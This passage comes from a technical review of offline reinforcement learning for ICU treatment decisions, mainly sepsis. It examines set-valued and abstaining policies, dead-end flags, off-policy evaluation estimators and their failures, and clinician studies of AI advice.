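The team tested the method on records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, using 750 patient states and 25 dose combinations. With ζ at 0.05, half the states had more than one option, and healthier patients had more options on average. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because treatment matters less when a patient is stable, but the reward scale could produce the same pattern. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. Ignoring discounting, a patient with a 90% chance of survival has a value of 80,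 so the 5% tolerance is 4, or two survivors per 100 patients. At a 60% chance, the value is 20 and the tolerance is 1, or half a survivor per 100.

Some lists are also hard to accept, because the method sometimes treated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to giving neither. The researchers suggest that these patients may be so ill that they do equally badly either way. Too little data, or differences in severity that were not recorded, could also explain the result, so a doctor should not treat such a list as a reason to withhold both drugs.

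Choosing from the lists lowered the estimated value by 8% with one estimator and 3% with another, compared with always recommending the best treatment. Both estimates were still above the clinicians' observed average.

### A small gap or an uncertain one

Tolerance rules ask whether the estimated gap is small. Interval rules ask whether the data show which treatment is better. The two can give opposite answers:

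| Scores | 95% interval for the gap | Kept with a 5% tolerance | Kept if the interval includes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.78 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Both | Only the higher |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | −0.05 to 0.25 | Only the higher | Both |

In the top row, the doctor knows that choosing the lower-scoring treatment would mean at most about three fewer survivors per 100 patients. In the bottom row, it could mean anywhere from 25 fewer to 5 more. Calling two treatments nearly equivalent is justified only if the whole interval lies within a margin that doctors and patients would accept. Choosing between the treatments in the bottom row requires more evidence, or a doctor who knows something that isn't in the records.

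Gutman and colleagues use the interval to decide when to make no recommendation. Their system defers to the doctor if the interval for the treatment effect includes zero, or if nearly all similar patients received the same treatment. The interval can allow for a chosen amount of hidden confounding as well as chance.

The study applied this method to patients with heart failure who developed kidney injury in hospital, where doctors had to decide whether to reduce diuretics. Of 530 test stays, the system set aside either 49 or 69 because similar patients nearly always received the same treatment. The count is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for how many stays remained. The system deferred another 139 because the interval included zero, so between 35% and 39% of stays got no recommendation. These intervals allowed only for hidden factors that change the odds of treatment by about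 10%, and did not account for chance. More cautious settings would lead to more deferrals.

The team also tried a policy that made a recommendation only when all its models agreed. Patients' kidney function recovered by an estimated 34% on average under this policy, compared with 46% under the best single model and 22% under the doctors' own choices. Requiring agreement may therefore lose some benefit, although the best single model's lead probably comes partly from its being selected as the best of several on the same test data.

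### Set-valued policy learning

With more than two treatments, a system can rule out some and let the doctor choose among the rest. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) calculate an interval for each treatment's expected outcome, find the highest lower limit, and keep every treatment whose upper limit is at least that high. For example, if the intervals are 0.74 to 0.86 for A, 0.70 to 0.86 for B and 0.67 to 0.73 for C, the highest lower limit is A's 0.74. A and B stay, and C is ruled out because its upper limit is only 0.73.

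The rule uses a separate interval for each treatment's value, so it can keep a treatment that an interval for the difference between two values would rule out. If A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.70, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, B's upper limit of 0.78 keeps it on the list. But the interval for the difference excludes zero, even if the errors are independent, so it would rule B out.

If the intervals are valid, the list contains at least one best treatment with probability at least 1 − α, where analysts choose α, often 0.1. Some treatments on the list may still be poor, because a list of all the treatments would always meet this guarantee.

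The team's second method works with any procedure that recommends one treatment:

1. Use that procedure to label a supposedly best treatment for each patient in a separate sample.
2. Predict how far the outcome with the labelled treatment falls below the outcome with the best alternative.
3. Take roughly the 90th percentile of these shortfalls as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, keep every treatment whose predicted shortfall is no larger than the cut-off.

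The labels may be wrong, so the researchers replace a share of them with random treatments, which raises the cut-off and lengthens the lists. The guarantee holds if this share is large enough, but the required share depends on quantities nobody can observe.

In a simulation with four treatments, two tied for best for some patients and a third was best for the others. With a linear model, the interval method listed exactly the two tied treatments for 81% of the patients who had a tie, and only the best treatment for 100% of the others. With a random forest, these figures fell to 31% and 18%. When the second method used labels from a poor procedure, its lists always included a best treatment, but only because they contained an average of 3.45 of the four treatments.

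The value of a list also depends on how doctors choose from it. If a list contains two treatments worth 0.80 and 0.70, its value is 0.70 by Tang's worst-case rule, 0.75 if doctors choose at random, and 0.79 if they choose the better one nine times in ten. Fuentes-Vicente's team reports values for random choice and for choices that follow doctors' past habits.

In real records of 18,538 fertility treatment cycles, the methods kept several of the six hormone doses for most patients, so a doctor could choose the lowest of these to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries. For trauma patients who might need a massive transfusion, the selected method deferred in 15% of test cases. The estimated values of all the methods were close to that of the doctors' own decisions, so there was no clear sign that the lists would improve survival.

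### Giving credit for abstaining

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, build the option to abstain into the search for a policy. The method handles one decision between two treatments:

1. On half the data, find the best rule of an allowed type, such as a small decision tree, and all the rules that do nearly as well.
2. Change each of these rules so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
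3. On the other half, choose the changed rule with the highest value, crediting each abstention with the average outcome of the two treatments plus a bonus p.

If treatment A saves 75% of patients, treatment B saves 70% and p is 0.05, abstaining scores the average of the two rates plus p, which is 0.725 + 0.05 = 0.775. This is higher than the score for either treatment. Abstaining scores higher than both treatments whenever their rates differ by less than 2p.

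This guarantees that the shortfall from the best allowed rule decreases roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of patients, instead of the usual 1/√n. With a hundred times as many patients, the shortfall shrinks about a hundredfold instead of tenfold. But the calculation counts the bonus for abstaining as if patients received it. If a coin toss replaces each abstention and the bonus is removed, the guaranteed rate goes back to 1/√n. In the example, always choosing A would beat a coin toss by only 0.025. A doctor could deliver the full 0.05 only by knowing which of these patients do better on B.

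A more practical version doesn't rely on the bonus being real. It uses an existing treatment policy wherever the rule abstains, and adopts the combined policy only if fresh data show, with 95% confidence, that it beats the existing one. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, this method adopted a worse policy no more than 5% of the time. It found improvements more often than the alternatives when there were 1,000 or more patients, but testing the best rule without abstention worked better with 500 or fewer.

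### Flagging treatments to avoid

A system can also use action values to warn against dangerous treatments without ranking the others. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They train two networks without discounting. One learns Q_D from a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, and the other learns Q_R from a reward of 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise.

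With perfect estimates, −Q_D is the chance of death if the patient gets this treatment now and the best care afterwards. The rule limits how often a policy may choose each treatment:

probability of choosing a ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

A treatment with a Q_D of −0.8 may account for at most 20% of choices. These limits can't always be met, because the doctor has to do something even when they add up to less than 100%. If only two treatments are available and both have a Q_D of −0.8, the limits add up to 40%, and in a true dead-end every limit is zero.

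The system raises flags instead. A treatment gets a red flag when Q_D is below −0.25 and Q_R is below 0.75. If every stay ends in recovery or death, both conditions mean that the estimated chance of death is above 25% even with the best later care. Requiring both therefore helps guard against errors in training the first network, but not against errors in the records that both networks learned from. A red flag can also mean an estimated chance of death only slightly above 25%, so it does not mean that death is certain.

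The team used 19,611 records of patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. In the test set, 24 hours before the end of the record, the system flagged more than 12% of treatments given to patients who died and 0.6% of those given to survivors. The test set had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If all their records went back that far, there would be about 34 flags for patients who died and 16 for survivors, so a single red flag would be wrong about a third of the time. Flags that lasted were more informative, since 32.6% of patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

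Fatemi and colleagues argue that finding treatments to avoid takes less data than finding the best one. That is plausible when a treatment is followed by death in many similar patients. But Q_D assumes the best later care, so training it involves taking a maximum over treatments that the records may barely cover. The team used ordinary double Q-learning and acknowledges that extrapolation error is likely. To limit this error, they flagged a patient's state using the median score across treatments instead of the best score, so a flagged patient may still have a good option.

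The team also looked at 151 patients around the time of their first flag. Estimated values dropped four to eight hours before it, just as doses of fluid and vasopressors rose sharply, and the treatments given scored well below the top five of the 25 options. The researchers suggest that treatment choices may have contributed to the decline. But doctors also give more of these drugs because a patient is getting worse, and similar average measurements before the flag can't rule out unrecorded differences.

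Some dead-ends may partly reflect decisions to stop treatment. The study counts a record as ending in death even if the patient asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected life support. One patient's notes discuss moving to comfort care only. If doctors often stop treating patients in a certain state, the records will show that such patients die, whether or not further treatment could have saved them. Fatemi and colleagues warn that nobody should use the flags alone to deny a patient treatment.

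## Testing scores against held-out patient records

Analysts can check action values against patient records kept out of training. They can see whether doctors gave both treatments to similar patients, and estimate how patients would fare on average if doctors followed the resulting recommendations. But these records usually come from the same doctors as the training records, so they share any hidden confounding.

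### Checking support

The simplest check is to count the similar patients who received each treatment. Published minimums, such as the 5, 10 or 15 similar hours in the ECMO study, are mostly conventions. For a survival rate of 70%, 5 independent cases give a standard error of about 20 points, and 15 cases give about 12. An analyst can instead set the minimum based on the size of the difference that matters. If 75% of patients survive with A and 70% with B, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero only with at least about 610 similar patients on each treatment.

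Counting similar patients requires a definition of "similar." *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) uses a decision tree that predicts which treatment doctors chose. The tree splits patients on one characteristic at a time until each group contains people whom doctors treated in much the same way. The share of a group that received a treatment is the estimated probability of that treatment for patients in the group, and a doctor can read the rules that define the group. In a large group of patients with rheumatoid arthritis, the estimated chance of switching drugs at a visit was below 7%, so the records contain little evidence about how switching would work for them.

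Distance measures do not rely on fixed groups. Wanjari's penalty, for example, is based on distance to the ten nearest recorded cases. Its cut-off came from preliminary tuning and always classes the closest 30% of cases as safe, however sparse the data are.

Such a distance can also depend far more on the patient than on the treatment. Two patients who differ at random on 50 independent standardized measurements are typically about 10 units apart. Changing one patient's dose by one unit increases that distance only to 10.05. To compare A with B, it is more useful to measure the distance to the nearest patients who received A, and separately to the nearest who received B.

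### Weighted importance sampling

In weighted importance sampling, the method behind the AI Clinician's estimated value, each patient's weight is

w = product over all decisions of [ π(a | s) ÷ b(a | s) ]

where a is the treatment the patient received, π is the probability that the policy would choose it, and b is the probability that clinicians would. With G for each patient's recorded return, the estimate is

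value = Σ wG ÷ Σ w

One policy starts everyone on A and gives rescue therapy to those who do not improve. In the earlier table of 400 patients, doctors gave A to half the patients and rescue therapy to half of those who did not improve on A. The 100 patients who improved on A each get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, the 50 who received rescue therapy after A each get 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 4, and everyone else gets 0. In the first group 90 patients survived, and in the second 30 did, so the weighted number of survivors is 2 × 90 + 4 × 30 = 300. Dividing by the total weight of 400 gives an estimated survival rate of 0.75, which matches the action value of A with the best later care.

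The method needs no model of how patients respond to treatment, but it does need accurate treatment probabilities. If doctors gave a treatment to 5% of similar patients and the model estimates 1%, the weight is five times too large. Three such errors in one stay make the weight 125 times too large. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Position* that the model of doctors' choices tended to make its largest errors where its probabilities were smallest, where errors distort the weights most. A standard recalibration pushed more probabilities towards 0 and 1 and made the largest weights even larger.

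### Effective sample size

The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would carry about as much information, comes from the same weights:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

In the example, it is 400² ÷ (100 × 2² + 50 × 4²), or about 133 of the 400 patients.

Longer stays reduce it very quickly. If doctors match a fixed policy 60% of the time, and each decision is independent of the others, about 78 of 1,000 patients match it over five decisions and practically none over twenty:

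| Chance of a match at each decision | Patients matching after 5 decisions | After 20 | After 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78 | 0.04 | practically 0 |
| 90% | 590 | 122 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 951 | 818 | 448 |

At a 60% match rate per decision, an analyst would need about 2.7 million patients to find 100 who match on all twenty decisions. The effective sample size is at most the number of matching patients, and it is smaller when their weights differ.

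Softening a policy so that mismatched records keep some weight, as the AI Clinician's evaluation did, helps only a little. If the policy gives the recommended dose combination a 99% chance and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 24, a single mismatch makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, assuming doctors were equally likely to choose either treatment. In a simulation by Tang and Wiens, softening by 10% worked best for choosing among policies, but the estimate is then for a policy that departs from its recommendation 10% of the time.

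A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the records cover the policy. If doctors had never given rescue therapy, only the 100 patients who improved on A would match the policy, and the method would estimate 90% survival with an effective sample size of 100. The average weight across all 400 patients would reveal the problem, because it would be 0.5 instead of about 1.

### Fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimation

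Each round of fitted Q evaluation fits a regression to the target

r + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

and the policy's value is the average, over patients' first states, of Σ π(a | s₁) Q(s₁, a). The method learns from every record, including those where doctors did something else, and it doesn't need the clinicians' treatment probabilities. It does need enough rounds to reach the final outcome and a regression that predicts well for the treatments the policy would choose. If doctors had never given rescue therapy, the regression would still produce a value for it, with no drop in effective sample size to warn the reader.

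Doubly robust estimation starts from these predictions and corrects them with the weighted records:

value = average of { V(s₁) + Σ γᵗ⁻¹ Wₜ [ rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ] }

Here t is the decision number, starting from 1, V is the predicted value of a state under the policy, and Wₜ is the patient's weight up to decision t, divided by the average weight across patients at that point. If the model underestimates survival with rescue therapy by 0.10, as in the earlier example, its estimate of the policy's value is 0.70. The correction from the 50 patients who received rescue therapy, each with a weight of 4, adds back 50 × 4 × 0.10 ÷ 400 = 0.05.

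Double robustness helps little when two or three patients have most of the total weight, because the correction then depends mainly on chance variation in their outcomes.

### Two estimators with opposite answers

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, applied two of these methods to the same policy. Dexmedetomidine is a sedative, and the policy sets its dose every six hours for patients in intensive care. These are the results for 2,531 admissions, with 95% intervals:

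| Estimator | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | −0.051 (−0.077 to −0.025) | 0.390 (0.361 to 0.420) |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.283 (0.249 to 0.313) | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) |

The effective sample size for the learned policy was 3.33, so the second row provides almost no information about it. But the clinicians' figure in that row is informative, because when the policy under test is the clinicians' own, every weight should be 1 and the estimate is the average recorded return. Fitted Q evaluation underestimated this average by about 0.33, an error that makes up three quarters of the learned policy's apparent advantage of 0.44.

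The narrow intervals in the first row are misleading too. The team tested five parts of the data separately, and the fitted Q estimate for clinicians ranged from −0.570 to 0.436. In three parts, the estimate was higher for random dosing than for the clinicians. At a hospital in another country, both estimators favoured the learned policy, but the effective sample size was 8 of 274 admissions. Lee and colleagues call for further off-policy evaluation.

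### Testing the estimators in simulators

In a simulator, researchers can run a policy and learn its true value. Tang and Wiens did this in 2021 for sepsis, using simulated patients with four vital signs, a marker for diabetes and eight possible treatment combinations. They trained 96 networks with different settings and ranked the resulting policies with each estimator, using 10,000 simulated patients. Here are the correlations between the estimated and true rankings, averaged over ten repetitions:

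| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| A patient simulator learned from the records | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust estimation | 0.64 |
| Direct Q estimate | below 0.3 |

The doubly robust method ranked policies less accurately than either of the two methods it combines. The policy it ranked first was sometimes more than 0.5 below the best policy on a scale from −1 to 1. Direct Q estimates were nearly useless for choosing among these policies. This result matters more for readers of Q-values, because a direct Q estimate is the easiest figure to calculate.

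The top five policies under each of the four off-policy estimators usually included a nearly optimal one. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using importance sampling to shortlist policies, then the slower fitted Q evaluation to rank them.

The conditions were favourable. The simulated doctors chose treatments completely at random, so the records covered every option, and no measurements were missing or noisy. Some of the 96 networks had trained for only one round and others for 32, which probably made the worst policies easy to spot. When the test data came from doctors who nearly always chose the best treatment, the estimators picked slightly worse policies.

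*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) is a harder test, which simulates fictional diseases with 16 treatments and hidden disease states. Even with 131,072 simulated patients in each test set, estimates of a policy's return were reasonably accurate only when the policy stayed close to the treatments in the data. Weighted importance sampling had a typical error of 2.3 points for a policy that imitated those treatments and 10.7 for CQL, the policy that performed best. A simple regression on returns had an error of 106 for CQL. For comparison, CQL's true average return in one of the eight diseases was about 79.

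The two studies are compatible because *EpiCare* did not test fitted Q evaluation, and it measured errors in the values themselves, which can be large even when the ranking is right. Hargrave and colleagues expect the estimators to do worse in real clinics, where the problems are harder.

### When random dosing beats doctors

Real patient records don't contain a policy's true value to check estimates against, but an estimator that rates random dosing above doctors' dosing is probably wrong. Luo and colleagues used this check on sepsis records from the Boston database. They ran 17,550 evaluations, comparing ten policies, including five naive ones, on nine measures in 13 patient groups, with three rewards and five random seeds.

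One reward subtracted points for abnormal vital signs and for death, so values nearer zero are better. The doctors' recorded average was −4.39. Weighted importance sampling estimated −3.84 for random dosing, which was better than the doctors' average and the −4.10 estimated for CQL. Another naive rule scored best of all ten policies. The doubly robust estimates were even less plausible. They were far above the doctors' average for every policy, including −0.19 for always giving the maximum doses. Luo and colleagues attribute this to errors in both the treatment probabilities and the predicted values.

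Matsson's team found the same problem in their sepsis data. Random treatment scored 97.9 on a scale from −100 to 100, which corresponds to 99% survival, but 86% of patients actually survived. The effective sample size was 1.6 out of 2,297. A good score for random treatment is a strong reason to distrust an estimator's scores for other policies, though a bad score does not prove the estimator reliable.

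### Policies designed for testing

Matsson and colleagues avoid the problem by building policies that the records can test. Their simplest policy gives each patient the treatment that doctors most often chose for similar patients. Here is how its effective sample size compares with those of four policies from reinforcement learning:

| | Rheumatoid arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the test set | about 779 | 2,297 |
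| Most common treatment | 406 | 64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 to 7.3 | 1.7 to 19.3 |

For sepsis, the most common treatment had an estimated survival rate of 87.1%, compared with 85.8% for the doctors. But across 50 random splits of the data, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 83.4% to 91.5%. Choosing among the three most common treatments in the doctors' usual proportions raised the effective sample size to 629 and gave an estimated survival rate of 87.6%, with a much narrower range. The patients who received unusual treatments may have been sicker in ways the tree did not capture, and the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured confounding could remain.

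These policies can't differ much from current practice. When the team instead chose whichever of the three common treatments had the best recorded outcomes, estimated survival rose to 92.7%, but the effective sample size fell to 6.9.

*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* makes recommendations only where doctors had used several treatments for similar patients. Its policies had higher estimated values than current practice under all three rewards, with effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. A large effective sample size partly reflects how often the policy agrees with doctors, so it makes the estimated average value more reliable but adds little evidence about the treatments on which they differ.

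### Grading a policy by its own scores

A direct Q estimate of a policy's performance is calculated from the same scores used to choose its treatments. The highest score in any state is at least as high as the score of the treatment the doctor gave, so a policy that always chooses the highest-scoring treatment can never do worse than the doctors by this estimate.

If 25 dose combinations were equally good and the errors were the same as in the earlier example of ten equal treatments, such a policy would appear to raise survival by about 10 points but would have no real effect on it. Direct estimates in the stroke registry were too high for the same reason.

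Training a separate value model on new patients removes this circularity, but testing many policies on the same patients brings some of it back. If 96 equally good policies have independent errors with a standard error of 3 points, the one with the best test result will look about 7 points better than it is. Analysts therefore need a third set of patients to estimate the chosen policy's value.

### A good average with a wrong ranking

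Even a perfect estimate of a policy's value says little about the ranking for one patient. Suppose 1,000 patients would ordinarily receive B, and a model recommends A to all of them:

| Patients | Survivors with B | Survivors with A |
|---|---|---|
| 900 common cases | 630 (70%) | 684 (76%) |
| 100 complex cases | 70 (70%) | 50 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 734 (73.4%) |

The policy saves 34 more patients and should pass the test. For the complex cases, however, its ranking is wrong and lowers survival by 20 points. No ranking based on the records can do better unless they contain enough information to tell these patients from the rest. Even if they do, the overall result doesn't show the error.

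The test also depends only on which treatment scores highest. A policy that always follows the highest score chooses A whether A and B score 0.75 and 0.70 or 0.75 and 0.10, so the policy's value can't be used to confirm the size of the gap. With 25 treatments, the other 24 could be in any order without affecting the result. If a patient is allergic to the top-ranked treatment, a successful test of the policy gives the doctor no reason to trust the scores when choosing between the second and third.

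MedGym shows how far the best average policy can be from the best policy for each patient. Wang and colleagues trained one policy for a whole simulated population and others for clusters of similar patients, then tested them on simulators of 70 new patients. With treatment changes at fixed times, the cluster policy led to less organ failure at the end than the population policy for 71% of patients. But the researchers chose each new patient's cluster using the patient's full record, which a doctor doesn't have when treatment begins.

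### Tests closer to the individual patient

Subgroup tests come closer to comparing treatments for one patient, if analysts define the groups by what doctors knew when they chose the treatment. Luo's team instead grouped patients by how quickly their condition changed during the stay, which treatment can affect. In one group that improved quickly, CQL scored −1.90 and the doctors −3.41, but random dosing also beat the doctors, at −3.14.

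An analyst can test a value gap by comparing two policies that differ in the present treatment but assume the same later care. However, the effective sample quickly becomes too small for a precise estimate. If a subgroup contains a tenth of the 133 effective patients in the earlier example, the standard error of its survival rate is about 12 percentage points.

Doctors can also test a model on cases where they already know what a sensible recommendation looks like. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes an error this could reveal. Doctors stop vasopressors when patients recover, but also when dying patients move to comfort care, and the records don't distinguish the two. A model may therefore learn to withdraw the drugs from patients who are getting worse. The paper reports that a standard evaluation based on mean squared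 error does not detect this. A doctor could check for it by entering data for a patient with falling blood pressure and rising lactate and seeing whether the model recommends stopping vasopressors.

Researchers can check every ranking in a simulator. The one Tang and Wiens used has 1,440 patient states and eight treatments, which gives 11,520 true action values to compare with the learned ones. Their study compared only the policies' overall values. A patient-level comparison would show how often a learning method ranks two treatments correctly and whether its mistakes occur mainly where the training data has few examples, but it could not confirm the method's scores for real patients.

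A randomized trial of A against B can test the scores on real patients without hidden confounding. The simplest version of the earlier check on value gaps groups patients by which treatment has the higher score, then compares the two trial arms within each group. If the rankings are right on average, A does better in the group where it scores higher, and B does better in the other. For this comparison to test the scores, later care in the trial must also resemble the care that the scores assume.

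Such a trial would need about 1,250 patients per arm in each group, or 5,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 70% survival. The largest sequential randomized trial that Hargrave and colleagues cite had 2,876 participants.

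## How doctors use treatment scores, and prospective evidence

A trial comparing treatments A and B could confirm that the scores rank them correctly, but it wouldn't show what doctors do when they see the scores. In two studies, researchers compared intensive care clinicians' decisions with and without treatment advice.

### Five treatments on a bar chart

For the 2023 study *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer Boston records of 18,143 patients with sepsis and designed a screen for it, the AI Clinician Explorer. One panel shows the action values of the dose combinations for the patient's state, leaving out any that clinicians had chosen five times or fewer in that state. This threshold is low, since six cases are too few for a precise estimate. The team saw from the panel that the model often gives several treatments similar values, so they looked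 for a way to show clinicians more than the top one.

Twenty-four clinicians from one hospital system each made decisions about four past patients while thinking aloud. The researchers picked cases in which the model's recommendation differed substantially from clinicians' most common choice. The first case came without advice, and the second with a short written recommendation. The third added a chart of the measurements that had most influenced how the model grouped the patient. In the fourth, clinicians saw a bar chart of five treatments, ranked by a "quality score" (the action value) and coloured by how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients.

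Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than with the written recommendation alone, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. The paper describes both charts as helpful but reports a statistically significant gain only for the chart of measurements. Clinicians' confidence in their final choice did not differ significantly between the four displays. They rated cases with the bar chart about one point harder than cases without advice. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system may explain some of these differences.

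The charts had little visible effect on agreement. Clinicians fully agreed with the model's recommendation in about 42% of decisions with each display, compared with 33% when they had not seen it. With 24 decisions per display, the difference is two decisions.

The recordings show more clearly how people used the scores. One clinician asked, "This higher score means that they had better outcomes?" and followed the chart. But the score is a model's estimate that assumes the best later care, not a record of how similar patients fared. Another gave up a plan to restart vasopressors because the colours showed that few clinicians had done so. Three others worried that this information would steer beginners towards common mistakes.

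Twelve of the 24 clinicians accepted some parts of the advice and rejected or delayed others, for example by giving the fluid now and waiting to see whether the patient needed the vasopressor. Seven ignored the advice, three either accepted or rejected all of it, and two always followed at least part of it. Each score is for a particular combination of doses, so it doesn't apply to a plan that keeps half the combination and postpones the rest.

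Some clinicians also found the options odd. The third of the five fluid levels was 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Eleven said they would first want to examine the patient, for instance by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The model had no access to the results of such tests.

### Advice in complex cases

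Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a model that does not use Q-learning. It produces its advice as follows:

1. For a patient in a given four-hour period, find the 100 most similar periods in other patients' records.
2. Sort them by which of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor decisions the patients received.
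3. Calculate the share of patients in each group who died in hospital.
4. Recommend the treatment with the lowest death rate.

These death rates depend partly on the care patients received afterward. Dividing 100 cases among 12 treatments gives an average of about eight each, so many of the rates must be based on few patients. The rates can also reflect how ill the patients were. One recommendation in the paper is to stop intravenous fluids and wean the patient off all vasopressors. Doctors tend to do this when patients are already recovering, so a low death rate in that group does not necessarily mean that stopping treatment helps.

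The team first used weighted importance sampling to evaluate the model on 6,928 patients. The reward was 15 for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments for changes in organ function. The model's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). If the whole difference came from mortality, it would mean roughly ten more survivors per 100 patients, ignoring discounting. That is a large gain given that the model agreed with clinicians on 90.5% of vasopressor decisions and 67.6% of fluid decisions.

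The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case:

| Patients with | Model's value minus clinicians' (95% interval) | Change from less complex cases (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Widely differing treatment options | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (−8.11 to −1.29) |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (−9.73 to −1.42) |
| At least four plausible treatments | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (−8.56 to 0.82) |
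| Severe organ failure | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (−4.26 to 3.19) |

In the first three groups, the estimates favour the clinicians, but none of those differences is statistically significant. The data do show that the model did worse in the first two groups than in less complex cases.

### A recommendation, a shortlist or a warning

In the same study, 228 US critical care physicians then read descriptions of complex cases. Each chose treatments for four to six cases, with advice on all but one. Some saw a single recommended treatment, others saw two or three options to consider, and the rest saw one to three options to avoid. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

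| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference among the four observed rates was between giving one recommendation and giving options to avoid (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 1.39 to 3.12), so none of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice. The preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, found a smaller odds ratio of 1.46 for the same comparison, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

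Physicians who saw one recommendation did 24.5 points better than the 31.8% expected if they had always followed it. But by ignoring it they could have reached about 47%, the rate for unaided decisions, so ignoring poor advice could account for about 15 of those points. The other 9 points are the improvement over unaided decisions, which may be due to chance.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that physicians also turned poor recommendations into better plans. When the recommendation was good, the share of physicians choosing a plan one step away from it, such as the same fluid decision with one vasopressor instead of none, fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it. When the recommendation was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, and these neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. The team added this analysis after collecting the data, and the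 rise is not significant on its own. With advice, physicians also chose the recommended plan itself more often (26.8%, up from 8.0%), with no significant difference between good and poor advice.

The other two formats, which listed options to consider or options to avoid, had clearer drawbacks. Listing a treatment as an option to consider raised the share of physicians choosing it from 15.6% to 38.5%, again with no significant difference between good and poor lists. Lists from set-valued methods could have the same effect. When the options to avoid included good treatments, the share of physicians choosing one of the listed treatments fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Twenty-three participants said they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

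The single recommendation was labelled low mortality risk, with no number, so the experiment doesn't show how doctors would interpret a value gap of five points. It also measured agreement with specialists instead of survival, which matters for systems meant to improve on current practice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), a study that used simulated bedside scenarios, describes a "mysterious oracle dilemma" in which doctors must tell new and better advice from harmful advice when both depart from what they would normally do. Specialists' ratings can't resolve this, because a recommendation better than the specialists' own judgement would count as a poor one.

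### The vasopressin study

The strongest retrospective case for value-based advice is probably OVISS, which Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, carried out in patients whose blood pressure had dropped dangerously because of sepsis. Doctors usually treat them with norepinephrine first and may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. The model learned when to add it from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. For each hour, up to 120 hours after shock began, it chose between starting vasopressin and not starting it. The researchers then compared its rule with clinicians' decisions for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals:

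| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, those whose care agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The rule also did better under weighted importance sampling. Few studies of this kind have tested a policy at so many outside hospitals or checked it in so many ways.

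Some of those checks weakened the result. The association with mortality was no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted all parts of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. The E-value was only 1.46, and the same formula gives 1.27 for the end of the interval closest to no effect. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, name several possible confounders that the data did not capture, including the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection.

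The reward is also questionable because it can give a patient who dies a higher score than one who survives. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* (2025), an appraisal on a critical care website, lists 1 point for each hour survived and −20 for death, plus points for improvements in blood pressure, organ function and other measurements. Without the extra points, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours earns 24 points, and so does one who dies there after 44 hours. With the study's discount of 0.99 per hour, the survivor's total is about 21 and the other patient's is about 23.

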